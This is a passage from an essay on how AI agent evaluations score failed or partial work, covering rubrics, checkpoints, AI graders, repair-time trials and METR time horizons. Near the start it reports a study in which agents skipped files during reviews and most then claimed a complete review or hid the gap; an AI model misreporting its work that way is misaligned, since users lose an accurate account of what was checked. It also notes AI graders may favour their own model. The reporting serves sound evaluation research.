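*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an agent can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it is reliable. Two agents with the same pass rate can therefore differ in value if one's failures are easier to spot.

On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82.1% of tasks in each of two scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across the three models that Nadgir and colleagues ran in both scaffolds, OpenCode failed 20 times, always because it ran out of time, gave up without an answer or could not install the necessary software. CORE-Agent failed 26 times, and at least 14 of those attempts ended in a wrong number. A researcher notices a missing answer immediately but has to check a number to find out that it is wrong.

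The checking model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two agents, C and D, each pass 80% of tasks that take an hour by hand. When C fails, it stops without an answer, and the researcher does the task from scratch. When D fails, it returns a plausible result with one error that takes 10 minutes to repair. Finding an error takes the same time as in Lijo's example, and missing one does the same harm.

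| Average minutes per task | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 0 | 15.8 |
| Repair or redo | 12 | 1.9 |
| Later cost of escaped defects | 0 | 5.1 |
| Total | 12 | 22.8 |

Agent D takes almost twice as much of its user's time, although its failures are nearly finished and agent C's are worthless, because the researcher has to check all of agent D's drafts to find the one in five that is wrong. If the task took more than about 114 minutes by hand, redoing agent C's failures would take more time than using agent D, and agent D would be the better choice. The comparison also assumes that every answer agent C finishes is correct and that the researcher knows this, but real agents produce both worthless failures and nearly finished drafts with errors in them.

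When an agent delivers flawed work, an honest report can still make the failure visible. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files, some of which contained planted defects. In 68% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

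Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol opened every file about equally often, in 39 and 41 of 100 runs. Opus 5 disclosed the omission in 25 of the 61 runs in which it left files out, and GPT-5.6-sol in three of 59. A test that recorded only whether the review was complete would give the two similar scores, but Opus 5's user would know far more often that files remained unread. Both rates may be unusual, because the scenarios were demanding and the researchers had designed them mainly by testing Claude Opus.

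Scoring these reviews by the defects they found would not reward disclosure either. The agent missed 77% of the planted defects in runs where it admitted a gap, compared with 58% where it falsely claimed the review was complete and 32% where it opened every file. The runs with an admitted gap would score worst, even though their users had been warned. To credit the warning, an evaluator would have to record how many failures the agent disclosed as well as how many there were.

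## How partial-credit scores are built

Evaluators can give a failed draft partial credit to record how far it got. They usually calculate this credit by adding up the draft's scores on the criteria in a rubric, awarding points at checkpoints, measuring improvement over a starting solution, or ranking the draft against the work of human competitors.

### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that finished work should meet. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a rubric in the form of a tree. The whole replication is at the top, the paper's main contributions are below it, and specific requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes are at the bottom. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these bottom-level requirements.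 Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it runs, and some whether the output matches the paper's results.

The requirements are grouped in a tree. A grader marks each requirement as met or not met, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it. Suppose a task has two contributions, weighted 3 and 1, and matching the published result counts for half of the first. That result is worth 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5% of the total. Because the weights are set at each branch, dividing a branch into more criteria doesn't increase its share of the score, as it would if the criteria were simply counted.

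A partial-credit score is the share of requirements an agent meets, weighted by importance, so an agent can earn credit without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results would be enough to define a replication. They included the other requirements so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted rubrics for 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. It reruns each agent's work from scratch and scores only what the rerun produces. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 papers (14%).

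### Checkpoints with a bonus for finishing

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with internal websites and AI-played colleagues, and gave agents 175 office tasks. Each task has several checkpoints worth one or more points. The score is:

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

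In one task, the agent has to reschedule unfinished work, notify the people responsible, measure how much of a program its tests cover, write a report and revise it after feedback. An agent that did the first two steps and part of the third earned four of the eight points, for a score of 0.5 × 4/8, or 25%. It would have scored 44% with seven points and 100% with all eight.

The formula strongly rewards finishing, because a failed attempt always scores below 50%. It also lets readers work out how far the failures got. In 2025, the best agent completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, so its failures contributed nine percentage points. Failures made up 69.7% of its attempts, so they earned an average of 9/(0.5 × 69.7), or 26%, of the available points.

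*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of computer tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each. It checks only the final state of the computer, not the order of the agent's actions, to avoid penalising unexpected but valid routes.

### Improvement over a starting solution

Some research tasks have no natural end point, since a program can always be faster or a forecast more accurate. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning research tasks from METR, scales results so that the starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, use a similar formula for 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft:

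score = (r − b)/(c − b)

The score is (r − b)/(c − b), where r is the agent's result, b is the baseline set by the starting solution, and c is the ceiling, an estimate of what is achievable. If a program takes 100 seconds at the start and the ceiling is 40 seconds, an agent that gets it down to 55 seconds scores (55 − 100)/(40 − 100), or 75%. Results worse than the baseline count as 0%, and results beyond the ceiling count as 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average score, at 54.6%, compared with 44.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

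The score rewards measurable improvement, but its meaning depends on the ceiling. In OWE-Bench, six ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set, and two are targets that the task's authors chose. Cole and colleagues warn that the scores are not percentages of human ability.

A partial-credit score also depends on the unit of measurement. In an example from *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), an agent reduced a language model's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and a perfect score is 1. The agent got 71% of the way to perfect if progress is measured in perplexity, but 30% if it is measured in the logarithm of perplexity, as the benchmark does. Neither figure shows how many hours of work are left, since the last few per cent may take longer than everything before them.

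### Medals and ranks

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The grader finds where the agent's entry would have ranked among the human ones and applies Kaggle's rules for medals:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
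| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. In the original paper, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that a system given 48 hours per competition won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76.0%). Agents can use methods that did not exist when people entered these competitions, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the human teams.

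Medals reward beating other competitors, which can have little to do with how good or useful a solution is. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) placed gold-medal thresholds on a scale from doing nothing to a perfect score. Gold required only 10% of the possible improvement in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, but 99.7% in another.

The cut-offs can also separate entries that are almost equally good. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition to detect cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams had a perfect score of 1. An entry that scored 0.99996 won no medal, although an ecologist who needed a cactus detector would hardly notice the difference. *MLE-World* therefore relies mainly on the percentage of human entries that the agent beats, which avoids the cut-offs but still depends on who entered.

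### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training method makes a language model give fewer false answers. The finished work is a table of results and the code that produces it. A researcher would need ten hours: eight to write and check test questions, 110 minutes to write the code, and ten minutes to start the program and check the table. Two drafts receive these marks:

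| Criterion | Weight | Draft with leaked questions | Draft that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test questions are sound and not in the training data | 20% | Fail | Pass |
| The code trains the model with and without the method | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| The code scores the answers correctly | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| Both training runs finish | 20% | Pass | Fail |
| The program scores every answer | 20% | Pass | Fail |
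| The table gives both error rates and their uncertainty | 20% | Pass | Fail |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **40%** |

In the first draft, the agent copied the test questions from the documents it used to train the model. The model may have memorised the answers, so the table doesn't show whether the method works. The researcher has to write new questions and run the experiment again, which takes eight hours and ten minutes.

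The second draft has good questions and correct code, but a wrong folder name stops the program before training begins. The researcher corrects the name, restarts the program and checks the table later, which takes ten minutes of working time. The first draft scores twice as high as the second but needs 49 times as much repair work.

Some benchmarks use stricter rules for serious flaws. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, certain failures reduce the whole score to zero. In OWE-Bench, a building design earns credit for low cost only after it passes structural checks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) gives −1 instead of 0 for a criterion that the draft contradicts, which would lower the leaked draft's score from 80% to 60%. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests a method in several settings and takes the geometric mean of the results, so a zero in any setting makes the whole score zero.

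These rules can stop a fatally flawed draft from scoring well, but they don't help a draft that needs ten minutes of repair. If sound questions were mandatory, the leaked draft would score zero. But completed training runs would probably be mandatory too, so the nearly finished draft would also score zero.

### Why points differ from working time

Easy steps can earn a lot of credit. In one of TheAgentCompany's tasks, which is to set up a database server, agents earn one of the six points for downloading the server's code with a single command. In PaperBenchX, agents averaged 63% on setting up the scientific model and 62% on running it, but only 43% on showing that the output supported the paper's claim. Starace and colleagues also tried grading only the code that agents wrote, without running it. For OpenAI's o1 model, these scores correlated only weakly with those on the full benchmark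 (r = 0.48).

The weights usually reflect what the rubric's author considers important. Starace and colleagues say that their weights do not necessarily reflect how hard each part is. In the worked example, the test questions count for 20% of the score but take 80% of the working time. If the weights were based on time, the leaked draft would score 20% and the stopped draft 98%, close to the share of the work each one saves.

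Even those weights would understate the draft's usefulness if the folder error counted against a criterion for correct code. The draft would lose credit for up to 110 minutes of work because of an error that takes seconds to fix. The time needed to do a step from scratch can differ greatly from the time needed to fix a mistake in it.

An agent can also lose points at several later steps because of one error. In the rescheduling task from TheAgentCompany, the agent lost a point because it could not measure test coverage, then lost three more for the report and revisions that should have followed. A PaperBench draft without a script to rerun the experiments gets no credit for any requirement about running code or matching results, even if someone could write that script quickly. A reader can't tell from the total score whether the agent made one mistake with many consequences or many separate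 mistakes.

An early mistake may instead have no effect on later marks, as with the leaked questions. In PaperBenchX, 304 attempts scored at least 80% both for setting up the model and for running it, but only 53 (17%) counted as full reproductions. On one task, involving a component that passes light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra received full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validating the result.

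### How often AI graders are wrong

Grading one PaperBench attempt can take a human expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used an AI grader that cost about $66 per attempt. They tested it on hand-graded replications of five papers. The AI agreed with the human grader on 83% of requirements, and its F1 score was also 0.83. F1 combines precision (the share of requirements marked as met that really were met) and recall (the share of met requirements that the AI found).

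Such errors do not cancel out over a long rubric. Suppose the grader gets 17% of verdicts wrong, whether or not the draft meets the requirement. If the draft really meets a share p of the requirements, its expected score is:

0.83p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.66p

Because of the errors, a draft that deserves 20% gets about 30% and one that deserves 80% gets about 70%, which shrinks the gap between them by a third.

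The grader in that test ran on o3-mini, a model from early 2025, so newer graders may be more accurate. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared AI ratings with those of four human experts on 50 tasks and found a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The tasks and rubrics were different, so this result doesn't show that AI graders are equally reliable on research. Better graders can also be expensive. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade PaperBench and put the cost of one full evaluation of 20 papers at about $832.

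An AI grader may also favour drafts by its own model. Cole and colleagues cite this risk among their reasons for scoring OWE-Bench without AI graders. In PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6-sol graded every agent, including one that ran on GPT-5.6-sol. OSWorld 2.0 limits the effect of AI errors by using AI graders for less than 12% of the total score. *SLR-Eval* has the grader judge each criterion nine times and uses the median, which removes occasional errors but not those the model makes every time.

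### What graded scores show

Rubric scores can distinguish agents that look the same on a pass/fail test. In PaperBenchX, agents running Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven papers. Their average rubric scores were 52.5%, 49.2%, 45.5% and 40.8%. On 71 of the 93 papers, no agent fully reproduced the results, so a pass/fail score would not show how the agents differed on those papers.

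Scores for separate stages also show developers where attempts fail. A developer who knows that agents usually run the simulation but fail to validate its results can work on validation. The weights don't need to match working time for this purpose.

Partial credit can also record progress during a long attempt. Starace and colleagues graded copies of the work from different times and compared o1 with people who held or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. The model led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. Under pass/fail grading, both would probably have failed every time.

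A person who receives a draft wants to know instead how much work remains. METR's repair estimates and its maintainers' progress ratings are relevant, but both are judgments rather than measured hours.

### Scoring the work left

If f is a draft's repair share, a score of 1 − f measures the share of the unaided work that the draft saves. In the worked example, the leaked draft scores 18% and the draft that stopped early scores 98%.

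The score leaves out review time, R, which someone deciding whether to use an agent also needs to count. If H is the unaided time, the total saving as a share of H is:

1 − f − R/H

If each draft takes two hours to review, R/H is 20%. The nearly finished draft then saves 78% of the researcher's time, while the leaked one adds about 2% to it.

Counting edits would be easier than timing people, but it can mislead. *DescribePro* (2025) studied people who wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. They changed an average of 51 characters per description when they started from an AI version and 137 when they started from another person's. The times were similar, at just under 24 minutes with the AI version and just over 21 with the other person's.

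*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that the share of text people changed tracked the time they spent fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.71. Among the better AI drafts, where people kept 93% of the text, the correlation was only 0.40. So edits are a worse guide to time spent when drafts are good, perhaps because a larger share of that time goes to reading and checking. A research draft can take hours to check even if only one number needs changing.

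Grammar researchers already score tools by the time needed to correct their output. *Time Is Effort* (2025) measured correction times for text from two grammar tools, then fitted a statistical model to predict the correction time for new output. The same approach could work for research drafts if evaluators first collected enough repair times.

### A randomised test of repair time

The most direct way to measure what a draft is worth is to give it to some researchers, give others an empty folder, and time both groups until the work is finished. The test could work as follows:

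1. Evaluators choose tasks with a clear standard for finished work. An agent attempts each task, and the evaluators keep every draft, including the failures.
2. For each task, chance decides whether a researcher receives the agent's draft or starts from nothing. Each researcher does several tasks under both conditions, but never the same task twice.
3. Software records working time from the moment the researcher opens the folder, including time spent reading the draft. It records the time that programs run unattended separately.
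4. Auditors who don't know how each piece of work began check it against the same standard. Work that falls short goes back to the researcher, and the clock starts again.

The average time in the empty-folder group is an estimate of H. The average time in the draft group is review time plus repair time. The difference between the two averages, divided by H, is the share of time saved. Estimating f also requires the review time, which is hard to separate from repair time because people often review and repair a draft at the same time.

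The evaluators also have to decide which tools people may use. If only the draft group can ask an agent for repairs, the test measures the benefit of the draft and the agent together. A third group, with an agent but no draft, would show how much the draft itself adds.

Other studies have used parts of this design. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned researchers to carry out either an AI's or a person's research idea. Reviewers then judged the finished code and papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The researchers started from ideas, though, not from attempted work.

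*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) timed people randomly assigned to work with or without an AI design tool. Both groups had to work until their design matched the same picture, and those with the tool could finish by hand. Research tasks rarely have a finished version to copy, so auditors must decide when the work is done.

Timing only one of the groups is not enough. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), software recorded how long seven AI researchers took with an AI workspace, but their times without it came from memory. If people remember a task as longer than it was, the workspace will seem to save time even if it saves none. The small CORE-Bench trial by Nadgir and colleagues randomised access to an agent, but participants worked alongside the agent rather than taking over a finished attempt.

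The audits matter because people can finish quickly by accepting whatever draft they receive. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured the time between generating an AI cover letter and submitting the job application. Among people with below-average writing skills, 68% averaged less than a minute, as did 51% of the stronger writers. Measured repair times for these letters would be very short, whether or not the letters were any good.

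### People who run out of time, and discarded drafts

Some researchers will reach the time limit before they finish, and leaving them out can reverse the result. Suppose each group has ten people and the limit is eight hours. All ten people who start from nothing finish, in an average of five hours. In the draft group, six people finish in an average of three hours, but the other four are still trying to repair bad drafts after eight hours.

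If the evaluators count only those who finished, the drafts seem to save two hours. If they count eight hours for each of the other four, the average for the draft group is (6 × 3 + 4 × 8)/10, or five hours, so the saving disappears. The true average is higher, because those four have more work to do. Evaluators should therefore report the share of people who finished as well as the average time up to the limit. They can also use survival analysis, which treats an unfinished attempt as taking at least eight hours.

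Results from discarded drafts belong in the draft group. A researcher who reads a draft for an hour, gives up on it and takes five hours to do the task from scratch has spent six hours, and people who receive bad drafts in real work also lose that first hour. If the evaluators moved this result to the no-draft group or left it out, the remaining drafts would look better than the agent's usual output. Recording when people give up would also show whether they recognise hopeless drafts quickly.

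### What the test would cost

Working times vary a lot between people and tasks, so the test needs many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² results, where σ is the standard deviation of the times and δ is the difference to detect. If tasks take eight hours on average, with a standard deviation of four hours, and the evaluators want to detect a saving of two hours, each group needs about 64 results.

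The empty-folder group would work for 512 hours and the draft group for 384. If each audit took an hour, the total would be about 1,020 hours, or roughly $100,000 at $100 an hour. The total would be lower if each researcher worked under both conditions, because that removes some of the variation between people.

Wu and colleagues also spent more than 1,000 hours of expert time on PaperBenchX, but they could then use it to test ten agents. A timed test needs new participants for each agent. Evaluators could reuse the times of people who worked without a draft and recruit new participants only for the group that gets drafts, which would halve the number of new participants. But the two groups would then come from different periods, and the later group might be faster regardless of the drafts.

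### Expert feedback on each criterion

One way to give partial credit is to have experts say exactly what is wrong with each draft. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 322 simple jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They then marked every criterion as passed or failed and explained why.

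UpBench reports a completion rate and a rubric score. The completion rate is the share of jobs for which the draft meets every critical and important criterion. The rubric score is the share of all criteria passed, so an optional extra counts as much towards it as a critical requirement. According to the instructions, each criterion should take no more than a minute or two to check, so the rubric may leave out faults that are harder to see.

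When a draft failed, the agent received the expert's comments and tried again:

| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

These models date from 2025, and current ones might repair more. Yi and colleagues also note that they did not give agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the rescued jobs might have succeeded anyway. In the *Atria Dawn* project, agents recovered on their own from 23.0% of the worst difficulties that people reported. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two experts would give the same marks.

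Whether feedback is worthwhile depends on the value of the job. Yi and colleagues calculate the break-even value as the extra cost divided by the increase in the completion rate. If feedback for Claude Sonnet 4 added an average of $5 to the cost of a job, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than $5/0.115, or about $43.

The comments show what work remains but not how long it would take a person. The jobs had fixed prices, and the published description of the data lists payments and contract dates but no working hours. To measure f on these jobs, evaluators could randomly assign freelancers to start from either the agent's draft with the expert's comments or the client's request alone, then time both groups. They would also need to time the experts who write the comments.

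## How the scoring rule changes rankings, trends and forecasts

Forecasters of AI progress have to rely mainly on pass rates and partial credit until evaluators measure how long people take to finish AI drafts. The same progress can look sudden or steady depending on which score is used.

Take a task of 20 steps in which one wrong step spoils the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps don't affect one another, it gets the whole task right with probability p²⁰. It gets the first k steps right with probability pᵏ, so the average share of steps it completes before its first error is:

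(p + p² + … + p²⁰)/20

The table follows six imaginary generations of an agent, each making half as many errors as the one before, or slightly fewer:

| Generation | Chance of getting a step right | Whole task right | Steps completed before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% | 61% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 60% | 77% |
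| 6 | 99% | 82% | 90% |

The pass rate on a pass/fail benchmark would stay near zero for two generations, then rise from 1% to 82% over the next four. If evaluators ran generation 2 only 50 times, they would have a 56% chance of seeing no passes. By contrast, the share of completed steps rises by 12 to 21 percentage points with each generation.

The time a draft saves depends on what the researcher has to do after an error, so neither score measures it. If every step takes equally long by hand and review takes no time, generation 3 saves 12% of the researcher's time when one error makes the whole draft worthless, 40% when the researcher has to redo everything from the first error onwards, and 90% when only the wrong steps need redoing. If review instead takes a fifth of the unaided time, the 12% saving becomes an 8% loss, and the other two savings fall to about 20% and 70%.

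Real steps affect one another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least for models that did not reason before answering. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's tests of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Each model attempted most of the tasks several times. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. When an agent fails a task, it often seems to lack something the task needs, so switching to a better model may raise the pass rate on that task from zero to 100%.

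### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Researchers had the same problem with language models before agents were common. As developers built larger models, some abilities seemed to appear abruptly, and researchers called them emergent abilities. This worried people who work on AI safety, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In their example, the chance p that a model gets one token (a small piece of text) right rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has L tokens and the grader requires an exact match, the pass rate is roughly pᴸ, as in the 20-step task. If the grader counts wrong tokens instead, the score is roughly L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as models improve.

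They tested this by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored answers by exact match, the largest models appeared to gain the ability abruptly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing, performance improved gradually as model size increased. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models' accuracy, which had been zero on a shorter test, was low but above chance.

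Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the sudden gains that others had identified there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Later papers disputed how much this explanation covers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation where jumps remain under other metrics. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's threshold, although the rise from 20% to 90% looks like a jump.

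*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two multiple-choice exams, using versions of models saved during training. The researchers scored each version by accuracy and by two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. All three scores began to improve only after the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

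So a threshold can produce a jump, but it doesn't explain every jump, and the smoother curve isn't necessarily the true one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does for temperature. Also, someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with four of its five digits right, so for them the sudden rise in exact matches is real.

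A smooth measure can still help a forecaster predict a rise in the pass rate. In the 20-step task, the pass rate reaches 50% when the error rate per step falls to 3.4%. Someone who had seen the error rate fall from 40% to 20% could expect it to reach 3.4% between generations 4 and 5, even though the pass rate was still about 1%. This works only if the forecaster knows how the smooth measure translates into passes. With training loss, researchers may not learn the critical level until a model has crossed it.

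### How METR fits a time horizon

Evaluators can also make pass/fail results more informative by using tasks of very different lengths, so that even weak agents pass some of them. METR does this to measure an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure.

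METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. If it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and fails:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of passing is one half, so h is the time horizon. The other fitted number, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Under the formula, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

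Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made horizons four to six times shorter in the original study, but barely changed how fast they grew. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so at that pace agents would reach any given task length at 80% reliability about 16 months after reaching it at 50%.

Some tasks have no natural pass mark. In RE-Bench, where agents improve a starting solution, METR counts an attempt as a pass if it at least matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Suppose that average is 0.6 and an agent's four attempts score 0.55, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.65, so half of them pass. The same four attempts would all pass with a threshold of 0.5 and all fail with a threshold of 0.7.

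METR rates all RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, so a stricter threshold there would lower the long end of the curve, which would make the curve steeper and usually shorten the horizon. On the continuously scored tasks in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, a stricter threshold could move the horizon in either direction. The score an agent has to reach on these tasks also determines which human attempts count as successful. A higher target would make agents fail more often, but people would probably need longer to reach it too, so the task would count as longer.

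A small group of tasks can change a model's measured horizon a lot. On four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. These pass rates don't show whether the underlying scores rose a lot or only just crossed the threshold. When METR (2026) left out its public tasks, which include all of RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven.

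The shape of the curve also matters, because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. As a check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show it passing every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

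### Changes to the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed.

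Models soon became too capable for this suite too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

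The update also includes tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend measured on tasks that a program can check may therefore be weak evidence about research work of this kind. Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated on several measures, but it similarly notes that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way.

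The trend has been more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times from sources such as failed attempts and tasks that only a few people tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

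In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the errors may vary with task length. If experts would finish the longest tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but the short tasks only slightly faster, the true growth would be slower. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias, in which stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Witkin also notes that no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to real work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, but that success on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar rates.

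Equal distances on METR's chart may also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian used the models' results to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but it rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve allows for this, and it predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's curve did. The advantage was mostly for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

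### The same drafts under maintainers' standards

In March 2026, METR used its study of open-source maintainers to test how much the horizon depends on what counts as a pass. METR kept the same drafts and the same estimates of human time, and fitted one curve to the automated test results and another to the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon under automated tests | Horizon under maintainer review |
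|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The stricter standard cut Sonnet 4.5's horizon to about a sixth of its length and moved GPT-5 from second place in the ranking to joint last. METR found that GPT-5's code quality, which the automated tests don't measure, was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

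The exact horizons are uncertain because most SWE-bench issues take people similar amounts of time, and the estimates of those times are broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR had to extend the curve beyond most of its data to find a 50% horizon of two or eight minutes. METR's only firm conclusion from this analysis is that the gap between the two standards is large.

It is much less clear whether the horizon also grows more slowly under maintainer review. In METR's fit, the doubling time was 9.8 months shorter under automated tests, but the 95% interval ran from 158 months shorter to two months longer. The plain acceptance rates are also inconclusive. They rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard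 error of 12.1.

A forecast depends heavily on this unknown trend. Suppose someone wants to know when agents will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, getting there takes about 31 months from a starting point of 50 minutes and about 41 months from eight minutes. If the horizon under maintainer review starts at eight minutes and doubles only every eight months, it takes about 82 months, or nearly seven years.

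### A strict standard that moved quickly

Scores under a strict standard can also rise quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI draft with the professional's work and passed the draft only if it was at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

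Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a draft could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. This was a particular problem in design, where much of what a client wants is hard to write down.

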